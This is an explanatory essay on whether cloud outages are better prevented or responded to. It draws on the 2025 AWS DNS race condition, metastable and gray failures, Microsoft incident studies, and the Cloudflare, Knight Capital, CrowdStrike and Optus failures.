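Ten days after the outage, the programmer Waqas Younas published a working model of the race condition in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker* (2025). He modeled one Planner and two Enactors in Spin, a widely used model checker. He first checked the rule that DNS must stay valid even if an older plan replaces a newer one. After rereading Amazon's report, he tried a simpler rule, that nothing may delete the plan in use.

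Spin found that essentially the same sequence of events violated both rules. The faster Enactor applies plan 4 and starts cleaning up. It deletes plans 1 and 2 but leaves plan 3, which is too recent to delete. The slower Enactor then applies plan 3. When the faster one resumes its clean-up, it deletes plan 3 and DNS goes down. Spin had recorded only 23,201 different states of the model when it reported the first violation. Younas fixed the model by making the critical steps indivisible, so that no other program could act between them.

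The computer scientist Murat Demirbas built on this work in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*. He asked ChatGPT to translate Younas's model into the modelling language TLA+. The translation treated an Enactor's whole job as one indivisible step, so the race condition disappeared. It reappeared when Demirbas split the job into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up.

In his version, one Enactor takes a plan and stalls. A second Enactor applies the next plan and cleans up, but leaves the first Enactor's plan because it is not yet old enough to delete. The second Enactor then applies another plan. The first Enactor finally applies its old plan, overwriting the newer one, and the second Enactor's next clean-up deletes the old plan while it is in use.

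These models explain the failure well, but they are weak evidence that anyone would have found it beforehand. Both men had read Amazon's report, so they knew which of its thousands of systems to model and which steps mattered. Younas himself acknowledged the benefit of hindsight. Demirbas started from Younas's model, so his result isn't independent of Younas's. His faulty translation also shows how easily someone could have modelled the right system and still missed the race.

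However, an engineer who had never heard of the outage might well have written the rule "never delete the plan in use", and the model checker would then have searched for the sequence by itself. The flaw also belongs to a well-known type, in which a program checks a condition and acts on it later, when it may no longer be true. Demirbas thought anyone familiar with such systems could foresee how the race would unfold.

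The hazard analysis method STPA might have led to the same rule. If analysts had treated deleting a plan as a control action and asked when it would be unsafe, an obvious answer would have been "when the plan is in use". They could then have made the clean-up program check whether a plan was in use before deleting it, without having to imagine a delayed Enactor.

### Why Amazon's own methods missed it

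Amazon had formal models of many parts of DynamoDB, but Howard said it had none of the DNS system. After the outage his team built one in TLA+, with help from Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant. The model showed that the original design was correct, but over the years the code had come to differ from it in small details.

This weakens the case for anticipation considerably. Younas and Demirbas modelled the behaviour of the altered code, as Amazon described it after the outage. If Amazon's engineers had checked the design when they first wrote it, it would have passed. Howard himself said that having a model from the beginning wouldn't necessarily have helped.

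To find the race in advance, Amazon would have needed to keep comparing the code with a model as the code changed. After the outage, Howard's team asked Amazon Q to compare the new model with the program that had been running that day. Some of the differences it found had led to the race, but others were harmless simplifications in the model, so people had to judge which ones mattered. The team had fixed the fault and checked the repair by 22 October, two days after the outage, and the repaired version was running in every region by 28 October.

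That speed suggests that searching this one system would have been practical. It doesn't show how much work it would have taken to search every system of similar importance, when nobody knew which one contained the fault. Language models are reducing the work such searches take, so Amazon's failure to find the race condition in earlier years is weak evidence about what a company could find now.

Ordinary testing would probably not have found the fault. Howard said a test might run a million times without producing the unlucky order of events, and that an engineer who did see a failure might dismiss it as a passing glitch. Even a million clean runs would only rule out a failure rate above about three in a million. If Amazon applied one plan a minute in each of 30 regions, a rate of three in a million would still mean up to about 47 failures a year.

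Howard also described changes that could have limited the harm even if nobody had found the bug. Most new plans came from routine changes in capacity, which could have taken hours without causing trouble. With fewer plans, he said, the race would never have appeared. Amazon had spent years dividing DynamoDB into isolated copies called cells, but had not yet divided the DNS system, so one bad update could affect a whole region. With ten equal cells, it might have affected a tenth of the customers. Dividing the system this way is close to Perrow's advice to loosen coupling, though separate cells add complexity.

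### Metastable failure

The lease system's collapse after DynamoDB recovered fits the pattern of a metastable failure, an overload that sustains itself. Nathan Bronson and colleagues set out a framework for such failures in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). They wrote that engineers had mostly devised protections after failures had occurred, and that a systematic way to withstand unknown failures remained an open problem.

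Companies make systems vulnerable by running them efficiently. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, the service can accept 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database, which is ten times what it can handle. The database may stay overloaded, because the cache can refill only with answers from the database, which is too overloaded to provide them.

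Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. They attributed at least four of Amazon's 15 major cloud outages in the previous decade to this pattern, including a DynamoDB outage in 2015. Automatic retries sustained more than half of the 22 failures. Engineers ended over 55% of the 22 by shedding load, for example by refusing some requests, and restarts were another common remedy. Amazon's engineers used both on the lease system. Brooker (2021), in *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, had already called metastability an important reason why restarting a large system works so well.

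So the second stage of the outage was a familiar kind of failure, and Amazon's own researchers had been working on how to predict it. Five months before the outage, *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro et al., 2025) proposed a way to find vulnerable systems before they fail. Engineers start with a simple mathematical model that estimates how queues and retries will grow. They use it to identify dangerous settings, then test those in a simulation, on a dummy service, and finally on the real system.

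The researchers' example is a server that can answer ten requests a second and normally receives five. A client that gets no answer within five seconds retries up to five times. They simulated a ten-minute surge of 15 requests a second, followed by a return to normal. The server did not recover in the remaining 30 minutes when its queue could hold 150 requests, but it did when the queue could hold only 35.

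The server can handle 10 requests a second, so a request at the back of a queue of 150 waits 15 seconds. By then, the client has given up and sent more copies. With six attempts per request, five new requests a second can become 30, three times the server's capacity. In a queue of 35, the wait is at most 3.5 seconds, so clients get their answers before they retry. An engineer could have prevented this failure by changing one setting, without knowing what would cause the surge.

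A follow-up paper published in the same month as the outage, *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025), used such models to estimate how long a system will take to recover and how much engineers should restrict traffic to speed this up. In one example, a server that can handle ten requests a second stays stuck after a surge if requests keep arriving at 9.5 a second, but recovers quickly if engineers limit them to eight a second. The researchers report that they could find and reproduce metastable effects in industrial systems within hours instead of weeks, usually by modelling no more than three servers and queues.

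The method's simplest model becomes less accurate as retries multiply, which is when engineers need it most. In the dummy service, the share of requests that were retries was 20% higher than in the simulation, and the researchers had not yet explained why. Someone also has to choose which systems to model, and the model has to include the feedback loop that will cause the failure.

Some of those loops don't look like overloads. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace metastable failures to parts of a system that destabilise one another while each is stabilising itself. On a large gaming platform, this made the number of active servers swing up and down. The health checks that kept removing and restoring Amazon's machines look similar, though the paper doesn't analyse that case. The researchers redesigned the gaming platform's server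 manager and proved that it would settle after any of a defined set of shocks. Engineers can produce such a proof without first finding the fault, but they have to specify the shocks, and the researchers call their method "a modest first step".

Amazon could have discovered the weakness in its lease system by asking what would happen if a large share of the leases expired at once. That question requires no knowledge of DNS or race conditions. Amazon already tested how its systems behaved at large scale, but after the outage it promised new tests of lease recovery, which suggests that the existing tests had not covered recovery well enough.

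### What each side can take from the case

Advocates of anticipation can point out that adding one missing check would have prevented the entire 14-and-a-half-hour outage. But the check would have protected Amazon only against this race. If something else had made DynamoDB unreachable for two and a half hours, the leases would still have expired.

A tested procedure for renewing leases in batches would have helped regardless of why the database failed. It would not have prevented the first two and a half hours of the outage, but it could have prevented much of the rest. This supports the case for fast response, although someone at Amazon would have had to foresee the mass expiry of leases to write the procedure.

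Lorin Hochstein discussed the outage on Surfing Complexity five days later. He considered the missing recovery procedure another surprise, and said the switch for the health checks was the kind of manual control he recommends. He noted that Amazon's planned repairs focused mainly on preventing a similar failure. One of them, a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove, added more automation. He predicted that the next large Amazon outage would look "very different from this one" but would probably involve the same region, us-east-1.

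Amazon's later outages mostly support the first part:

- In December 2025 an outage of about 13 hours reportedly followed a decision to let Kiro, an AI coding tool, change a system that customers used, according to Capacity's *AWS outage linked to its own AI tools* (2026).
- In May 2026 a cooling failure in us-east-1 led to overheating and a loss of power, according to CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’*.
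- In July 2026 a routing problem cut connections to Amazon's Oregon region. Alarms alerted engineers within six minutes, and they completed a first fix 14 minutes later, according to IncidentHub's *The July 24, 2026 AWS us-west-2 Outage* (2026). Some customers lost connections again half an hour afterwards as the network re-established its routes.
- Amazon also suffered major outages in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, and said it could not restore data held only in Bahrain, according to outages.live's *AWS* (2026).

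None of these repeated the DNS race. But Amazon had repaired that race within days, so a prediction that the next failure would have a different mechanism was likely to be right. The causes were also familiar. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents at the large cloud companies mainly to software bugs, hardware limitations and cooling problems.

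The second part of the prediction, the location, relied on past frequency. AWS lists public summaries for 18 major events since 2011. Judging by their titles, at least 11 were in its Northern Virginia region (us-east-1), including the last four. Whether Hochstein was right about the location depends on which outage counts as the next large one. The cooling failure was in us-east-1, but the Oregon and Middle East outages were not. Amazon promises a public summary after any event with broad and significant impact, and by July 2026 it had listed none since October 2025.

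## Can monitoring catch a failure nobody imagined?

Amazon's alarms went off almost as soon as DynamoDB lost its address, although nobody at the company had foreseen the race condition. Critics of fast response doubt that monitoring will always work so well, because it measures only what someone has chosen to measure. They argue that it therefore depends on anticipation, just as prevention does. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020) describes how engineers have to decide what to observe, which pattern is worrying enough to count as a failure, and what to do about it. They make most of these decisions before any trouble starts.

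### Alerts on what users experience

The usual reply is that engineers can detect a failure without having imagined its cause. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* distinguishes what is broken from why it is broken, and an alert has to detect only the first. Suppose an online shop sets an alert for any five minutes in which fewer than 95% of payments succeed. The alert will go off whether the payments fail because of a bad release, an expired password, a cut cable or something nobody at the shop has thought of.

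Someone still had to anticipate that failed payments would matter. But that is easier than anticipating what might cause them to fail, because customers need only a few things from a shop, such as finding products, logging in and paying, while the possible causes of failure are too many to list. STPA analysts save effort in the same way by starting from a short list of losses.

An alert on the number of cars stopped in traffic would cover dark traffic signals, floods and holiday crowds. Waymo's new alert detects only a surge in requests about dark signals, so it would not help in a flood.

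Alerts of this kind come late because they go off when users are already suffering. Rabenstein (2016) quotes Google's engineers, who write that monitoring a service from the outside reveals "active—not predicted—problems". Google therefore also takes measurements inside its systems, which can give earlier warning but are harder to interpret in a large system. Rabenstein notes that a failed machine may not indicate a problem when machines fail all the time, and that a fully used processor could be good or bad.

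Engineers also have to measure from the right place. The Paper Trail describes a service whose probes run inside its own data centre and detect nothing wrong, while users outside have spent an hour trying to get through an overloaded firewall.

### Gray failure

Engineers call this problem gray failure. They had told stories about it for years before Peng Huang and colleagues defined it precisely in 2017, after studying incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. According to *Gray failure* (2017), a review that quotes their paper at length, a system has a gray failure when at least one program that uses it finds it unhealthy while the system's own failure detector finds it healthy.

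In one type of case at Azure, a customer's virtual machine had severe network trouble. The failure detector relied on an agent that ran on the same physical computer and checked the virtual machine over a local connection. That connection was fine, so no recovery began until a customer complained.

A fault can also look trivial from inside a system but seriously affect its users. Suppose a data centre has ten core switches, and one delays 5% of the messages it carries. Only 0.5% of all messages are late, which an engineer might reasonably ignore. But if each user's request needs answers from 100 servers, and each answer crosses a switch chosen at random, the chance that at least one answer is late is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39%. Networks usually send traffic around a dead switch, but not around one that drops or delays messages now and then.

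Quick reactions can make a gray failure worse. In another Azure incident, a storage server was running out of capacity, but because of a bug, the program that assigned work didn't detect this and kept sending more. The server crashed and restarted repeatedly. The failure detector detected the restarts and automatically took the server out of service. Its work moved to the remaining servers, which ran short of capacity and failed in the same way. Removing the server would have been the right response only if the restarts had had a different cause.

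Huang and colleagues wrote that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents. Li and Huang (2024) likewise wrote in *Gray Failure* that major breakdowns in cloud services tend to come from such subtle faults. Both statements draw on experience at Azure and may not hold for other companies' systems.

In *Paper review. Gray Failure* (2019), the computer scientist Murat Demirbas argued that gray failure comes from a gap in the specification, and doubted that it needed a new theory. If engineers had defined the healthy behaviour they wanted, they would have noticed that their detectors could not check it and added ones that could. He also advised them never to let software work around a fault without recording it.

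His argument supports the critics, because it makes detection depend on a definition that somebody writes in advance. Such a definition is easy to write for the virtual machine, which obviously must reach the network to be healthy, but harder for a company with thousands of customers who all use its cloud differently. Huang and colleagues considered it "practically infeasible" to track what every customer's program experiences, and proposed combining observations from many parts of the system. A single slow reply means little, but slow replies to 200 customers whose traffic shares one switch would identify the switch. The researchers left open where to collect these observations. Engineers who collect them close to the core of the system may miss what customers see, but if they collect them close to the customers, the software's own workarounds may hide the fault until late.

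*Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) compares failures that companies announced with those that users reported to the website Outage Report. Four of GitHub's five major failures appeared in both records, but only two of Amazon's four did. The records overlapped little when minor failures were included. This is weak evidence about monitoring, though, because a company may detect a failure without announcing it.

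### Who notices first

Microsoft's internal records are more informative. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in Microsoft services that run generative AI models. It compares them with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services.

| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
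|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitors reported | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate | 1.12 units | 0.65 units |

Incidents in the AI services took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate. Microsoft does not disclose the actual times, so only their ratio can be interpreted. "People" includes Microsoft's engineers as well as customers.

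Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of their monitors from other kinds of service. Making alerts more sensitive usually catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. For example, one of Microsoft's monitors reported an incident whenever more than 4% of calls failed within an hour, and a lower threshold would have caught more failures. But the AI services did worse than other services on both missed failures and false alarms, so adjusting thresholds would not have been enough, and they needed monitors that measured different things.

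A monitor that counts failed calls would also record some of their failures as successes. In 14.5% of the serious AI incidents, the main symptom was that the model returned an answer without any error, but the answer was bad or a filter for harmful content had malfunctioned. Faulty graphics processors, for instance, could make a model produce gibberish. Users were often the ones who reported these incidents.

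*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes an extreme case. Wu runs a personal assistant built from AI models, with about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks. A logging bug once saved an error page where the assistant expected news. The model turned the error text into a confident analysis of a made-up crisis at the AI company Hugging Face and sent it to Wu as a routine report, while every test passed.

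Wu studied 22 failures that had stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the assistant's output caught about 70% of them. That figure doesn't apply to failures in general, because Wu included only those that the automatic checks had missed at first. A review of 15 of the incidents is more relevant to the critics' case. The checks had prevented none of the 15, but after Wu added new ones, the checks could block 87% from recurring. Such checks are good at catching failures that someone already knows about.

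Even in Microsoft's more established services, people rather than monitors reported about one incident in seven. Engineers mitigated the incidents that monitors reported faster, and about 91% of these went to the right team first time, compared with about 86% of those that people reported. Part of the reason is that automatic alerts often link to a troubleshooting guide. Someone has to have seen a problem before to write a guide to it, so the incidents that monitors reported were probably also more familiar.

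*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), by Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu of Microsoft, covers 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 in a service that runs AI models to answer requests. Monitors detected about 74% of the incidents and people found the other 26%, well below the 38.3% in the earlier study. Monitoring may have improved, but the two groups of incidents differ. The later study covers only serious incidents in one kind of service, and about 74% of them produced a standard server error, which is easy to count. The paper still lists missing measurements, badly configured alerts and slow detection on rarely used models among the causes of trouble.

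### Stopping the harm without repairing the cause

Both studies support one claim made by advocates of fast response, that engineers can often end an incident without fixing the fault behind it. Chen and colleagues traced 21.5% of the serious AI incidents to bugs in code, but engineers ended only 7.6% of all the serious incidents by changing code. Even if all those changes fixed bugs, engineers must have ended about two-thirds of the bug-related incidents in some other way.

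Engineers improvised a solution to 22.4% of all serious AI incidents. When one customer's requests overloaded a service, for example, they temporarily limited how fast that customer could send them. They rolled back a change in 15.2% of incidents, and 19.7% ended by themselves. In the other cloud services, engineers improvised a solution to 54.7% of serious incidents. These improvised solutions are good evidence for the resilience researchers' view that people handle much of what a system's designers did not plan for.

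In the later study, about 28% of incidents needed a hotfix, an urgent correction to the software. That is much higher than the earlier study's 7.6%, perhaps because the two teams classified repairs differently. Still, most incidents in both studies ended without new code. In the later study, engineers ended many of these by redirecting traffic or adding capacity.

A mitigation like this leaves the bug in place, and the bug may cause another incident unless someone fixes it later. The studies classify the action that stopped each incident, so they don't show how often that happened.

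### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Engineers can improvise only if they have some idea of what to act on, and an unfamiliar failure can leave them without one for hours. The Cloudflare outage is a good example because the company published a frank account of its confusion.

Cloudflare's software scores how likely each visitor to a customer's website is to be a bot, using a file that lists the traits, or features, to consider. A database query generates a new version of this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare quickly sends each version to its whole network to keep up with attackers. According to Cloudflare (2025), the query did not specify which database to look in, because the engineers who wrote it had assumed it would return results from only one. At 11:05 engineers changed the database's permissions, and the query began to return duplicate entries.

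The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software had reserved memory for 200. The faulty file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed because it had no way to handle the error. (Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but twice 60 is only 120, so its account leaves part of the arithmetic unexplained.)

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
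| 11:28 | Customers' websites begin to show errors |
| 11:31 | An automatic test detects the problem |
| 11:35 | Engineers open an incident call |
| 13:05 | Engineers reduce the harm by making two services bypass the failing software |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the bot file is the trigger |
| 14:30 | Engineers have sent out a good file, and most traffic flows again |
| 17:06 | The last services recover |

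Detection took three minutes by this timeline, or 11 if the outage began at 11:20, as Cloudflare says elsewhere in its account. The test did not depend on anyone having imagined an oversized bot file. Understanding the failure took another two hours and six minutes, 70% of the time between detection and the main recovery.

The engineers were changing the database gradually, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part they had already changed. When half the database had changed, each new file would have had about an even chance of being bad. The network therefore kept recovering and failing, which the engineers at first took for a sign of an attack. The gradual change disguised the cause, and it did not limit the harm as gradual changes normally do, because every file went to the entire network.

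Cloudflare had recently faced a series of very large attacks, so it was reasonable to suspect another when its separately hosted status page also went down, but there was no attack and the page had failed by coincidence. Suppose the engineers had initially thought an attack and an internal fault equally likely. If they believed that an attacker would also take down the status page one time in five, and that the page would fail by chance in that hour only one time in 1,000, its failure would have raised the probability of an attack from 50% to 99.5%.

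The usual advice to roll back first was also hard to follow. The engineers had changed a database, but they first investigated slow replies from a storage service, and the connection between the two was not obvious. They were still able to reduce the harm with the bypass at 13:05, half an hour before they knew the cause.

Part of the outage was a gray failure. Customers whose traffic still went through an older version of the software saw no errors, but that version gave every visitor a score of zero, which marked them all as bots. Websites that blocked bots turned away real people, and an alert on errors would have missed this problem. Cloudflare's monitoring also slowed its traffic, because the debugging tools used a lot of processing power to collect details of the errors.

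The crash would have been easy to find in advance with a test using 201 features, as Yuan and colleagues' study of error handling would suggest. Cloudflare promised to check its own files as strictly as those from customers, which is anticipation. It also promised to add more switches for turning features off everywhere at once, which would help with failures of any cause. According to Cloudflare, its next major outage, on 5 December 2025, lasted about 25 minutes and came from configuration changes meant to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability. That outage was probably easier to trace, since the engineers were making the harmful change at the time.

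### How engineers correct their picture of a system

Engineers often have to discover that something they believed about their system is wrong before they can find the cause of a new failure. SNAFUcatchers, a research consortium of Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University, examined how engineers do this in its STELLA report. The report came out of a March 2017 workshop where about 20 people compared incidents from their companies.

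Engineers can't see software running, only screens, graphs and logs, which they interpret using a mental model of the system. David Woods argued that the more complex a system becomes, the less accurate any one person's model of it will be, a principle the report calls Woods' theorem. Models also go out of date as colleagues change the system.

In one of the incidents, a service that hundreds of teams used to build and test their software stopped responding. Engineers deleted some dead machines, raised a limit and restarted everything, but the problem returned each time. They then found errors in the logs that pointed to a message server run by an outside supplier. The supplier's staff said the problem was elsewhere, and their console showed the server as healthy, which is the kind of error that defines a gray failure. The engineers trusted the logs and moved to a new server, which solved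 the problem. They could do this because they had evidence besides the console and the means to act on it.

In another incident, even the simplest command took minutes to run because a program that recorded everything the engineers typed was waiting to write to a log that had become blocked further along. The fault was therefore slowing each step of the engineers' investigation, a possibility they considered only late in the response.

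In the common pattern the report describes, engineers began by looking widely for clues without a theory, then formed several theories, tested them quickly and dropped most. They used basic commands more than sophisticated monitoring tools, and different people contributed different pieces of knowledge. All the engineers were surprised at some point, typically when they learned that one part of the system depended on another.

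The report distinguishes situational surprises, which fit what people already believe about how a system works and can be prevented with better warnings, from fundamental surprises, which contradict those beliefs and which nobody can anticipate. It says that incidents in information technology are often fundamental surprises, but whether an incident qualifies depends on whose beliefs are considered. Someone at Cloudflare knew that the bot software had a limit of 200 features, and someone else knew about the new permissions, but the surprise came from the combination of the two.

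The companies chose their own cases, and in each one the engineers had contained the trouble. Without failed responses for comparison, the report can describe what skilled engineers do but can't establish which of their habits led to success.

### How well AI diagnoses incidents

Language models could shorten the slow part of a response, because they can read logs, code and records of recent changes much faster than people can. There is little public evidence on how well they do this. In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 incident reports from Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed the sentences that revealed the cause, gave eight models a short summary of each incident, and asked for the cause and a way to stop the harm.

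The researchers scored the answers by how closely they resembled the engineers' explanations. On BLEU-4, which counts matching runs of words on a scale from 0 to 100, the best model's first choice scored between 1.2 and 3.1, depending on the cloud service. On BERTScore, which compares meaning, all the models scored between 77 and 82. The proposed remedies tended to be generic.

These scores are a poor measure of whether a diagnosis is correct. In one report, a 2022 Gmail delay began when a configuration change affected how Gmail manages traffic. A model that blamed a configuration change affecting how Gmail stores messages would be wrong but match most of the words, while a correct answer in different words could score badly. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong cause may score highly. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the test, also scored slightly below the older GPT-4.1 on BERTScore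 for all five cloud services, which may reflect a difference in style. Better models have since appeared.

The task was also unrealistic. The Gmail summary contains little more than the fact that email was late around the world, and no engineer could find the cause from that. An AI agent working on a live incident would have logs and could run its own checks. The results are broken down by model and cloud service, so they don't show whether accuracy falls for new kinds of failure. In a further test, Tran and colleagues gave two models the five most similar past incidents as examples. The models' descriptions of causes improved slightly, but such examples help least when a failure has no close precedent.

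Tools in daily use have a better record, at least with familiar problems. *DrP* (Somani, Talwar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Meta has run for five years. Engineers write their usual steps for investigating a problem as a program, which runs automatically when an alert goes off. More than 300 teams use over 2,000 of these programs, which carry out 50,000 analyses a day. Meta reports that the system has cut the average time to resolve an incident by 20%, and by more than 80% for some teams. The simulations of incident data showed that averages like these can mislead, though a company with so many incidents gets steadier figures than most.

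DrP mostly automates what engineers already know how to do, so the 20% doesn't measure how well it handles unfamiliar failures. It also has more general methods, such as ranking thousands of recent changes by how likely each is to have caused the problem, and tracing a fault from one service into the services it depends on. These might have led Cloudflare's engineers to the 11:05 permissions change sooner, provided the tool had a record of how the database fed the bot software.

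Several companies, including Datadog, PagerDuty and Microsoft, now sell AI agents that investigate incidents. In Surfing Complexity's *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management*, Lorin Hochstein expects these agents to be useful, but doubts that a single agent will ever stop fixating, or pursuing one theory despite evidence against it. People fixate too, and colleagues with other views help them reconsider. He concludes that difficult incidents will need a team of people, agents or both, and found no product designed to coordinate such a team.

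A company could have ten agents each investigate a different theory at little expense. During Cloudflare's outage, at least one of them would have looked for an internal cause while the engineers worried about an attack. But copies of one model may all miss the same causes, just as some of the 27 independently written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on the same inputs.

Few researchers have tested such tools in live operation. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, reviewed research on the reliability and scalability of cloud systems, a much wider field than diagnosis. Of 1,003 studies whose setting was clear from the abstract, only 15.8% used data from live systems or real deployments.

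A fair test of how an AI agent handles surprise would use outages that began after its model's training ended and had a mechanism new to the company. The agent would get the alerts, logs and recent changes in the order the engineers got them, including false leads like Cloudflare's status page. Researchers would time how long the agent took to find the cause and count its harmful recommendations. Meta already replays past incidents to check changes to its investigation programs, so large companies probably have most of the data for such a test.

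## When damage outruns response or cannot be undone

Even if a monitor detects a failure immediately, there may not be enough time to stop it. The value of a fast response depends on how much of the harm occurs in the first moments rather than building up afterwards.

### Fewer incidents or shorter ones?

Suppose every incident costs a company a fixed amount, however short it is, and a further amount for each minute it lasts:

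yearly loss = number of incidents × (fixed loss + loss per minute × minutes)

The fixed part of the loss might include refunds, lost data and cleanup. If a company has ten 60-minute incidents a year, each with a fixed loss of $50,000 plus $2,000 a minute, each incident costs $170,000.

| | Incidents | Minutes each | Yearly loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 10 | 60 | $1.7 million | |
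| Duration halved | 10 | 30 | $1.1 million | $600,000 |
| Number halved | 5 | 60 | $850,000 | $850,000 |

Halving the duration of incidents and halving their number had the same effect on availability, because availability depends only on total downtime. Here prevention saves more, because it also avoids the fixed loss from each prevented incident. Faster response is the better choice only if it costs at least $250,000 a year less than prevention. If the fixed loss were $500,000 per incident, faster response would have to cost at least $2.5 million a year less, because halving the duration would still save only $600,000.

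The model treats all incidents alike, but a few very large losses can outweigh all the others. Suppose the same company also has a 1% chance each year of losing $500 million in a single incident. That adds an average of $5 million a year, so eliminating all its ordinary incidents would cut its expected loss by only a quarter.

The average also understates the danger. A company worth $400 million cannot spread such a loss over a century, because the first one would put it out of business. The chance of that happening within 50 years is about 40%. The company's incident records would probably not show the risk, since it has a 90% chance of going ten years without such an event.

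### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order router, the program that sends orders to stock exchanges, made unintended trades for about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

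The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, explained the fault in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Engineers had installed new code on the router's eight servers over several days, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked. That server still contained a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function was supposed to stop trading once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 engineers had moved the part that counted the shares and never retested the rest.

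The new code reused a switch that had once turned on the old function. When orders with that switch reached the eighth server, they started the old function, which kept trading because its check for when to stop no longer worked. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

Knight had installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but this gave little protection. The exchange programme that the code was for began only on 1 August, so Knight probably never used the switch before then.

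Knight also had a warning. Starting at 8:01 AM, 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function and reported an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, senior staff saw huge positions building up but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started the old function on those servers too and made the losses worse. Google's advice to roll back first and diagnose afterwards works only if the old version is safe under present conditions. At Knight it wasn't, because incoming orders now used the switch for something else.

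Disconnecting the router quickly would still have saved most of the money. If the loss grew steadily, stopping after five minutes would have kept it to about $51 million. But Knight's staff had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

An automatic stop would have been faster. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but nobody had connected the limit to the router. Knight ended up with positions of about $6.65 billion, so if they grew at a steady rate, they would have passed the limit within a second. A connected limit would sometimes stop legitimate trading if it were set too low, but it would work against any bug that produced a flood of orders.

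The SEC concluded that having a second person check the installation could have averted the event. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data in the live market by mistake. It changed the system involved but did not consider whether other systems could also send mistaken orders. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

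### CrowdStrike

Knight's losses grew every minute. The security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update fairly quickly, but this did little for the computers that had already crashed.

CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside Windows, where it can detect attacks early. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a file of new detection rules that made Windows crash. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that run critical services, as GeekWire reported. The published remedy was to start each affected machine in safe mode, a minimal version of Windows, and delete the file.

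CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the format for these rules, which had 21 fields, and the software on customers' machines, which supplied only 20 values. Earlier files accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never tried to read a value for it. One of the new rules required a particular value there, so the software tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, and Windows crashed.

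CrowdStrike's checking program had approved the file because it too was written on the assumption that there would be 21 values. The company's automated tests had also accepted anything in the last field. A test with a specific value in each field would have exposed the fault, and CrowdStrike has since added such tests. This failure, like the one involving Cloudflare's limit of 200 features, would have been easy to find in advance.

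The company had relied partly on the success of four earlier releases of these rules. Four successes rule out only a failure rate above 53%, and none of those releases had used the 21st field.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company didn't release its rule files in stages, because it designed them to respond quickly to new attacks. If it had first sent the file to 1% of the machines and waited for the results, it might have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

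In the loss model, a crashed machine is mostly a fixed loss. Withdrawing the file protected computers that came online later, but many of the crashed ones could not stay running long enough to download a correction. If half of the crashed machines each needed 15 minutes of work by hand, the repairs would take more than a million hours, or about 530 years of full-time work for one person. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its usual number of Windows machines were online again by 29 July. The time to repair was therefore 78 minutes if measured until the company withdrew the file, but about ten days if measured until customers had their computers back.

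### Optus

The Australian telephone company Optus could have reversed its failure in minutes, but took about 13 hours to notice it. Early on 18 September 2025, its contractor Nokia was preparing to upgrade a firewall in South Australia. An Optus engineer had decided to isolate the equipment first "to err on the side of caution", although the six previous upgrades of that type had not included this step. The instructions did not clearly tell Nokia to divert the traffic. Ordinary calls soon connected by another route, but most calls to the emergency number, 000, did not.

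Optus commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott, a business executive. Of 605 attempted emergency calls, 455 (75%) failed, according to a summary of the review published by TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications association.

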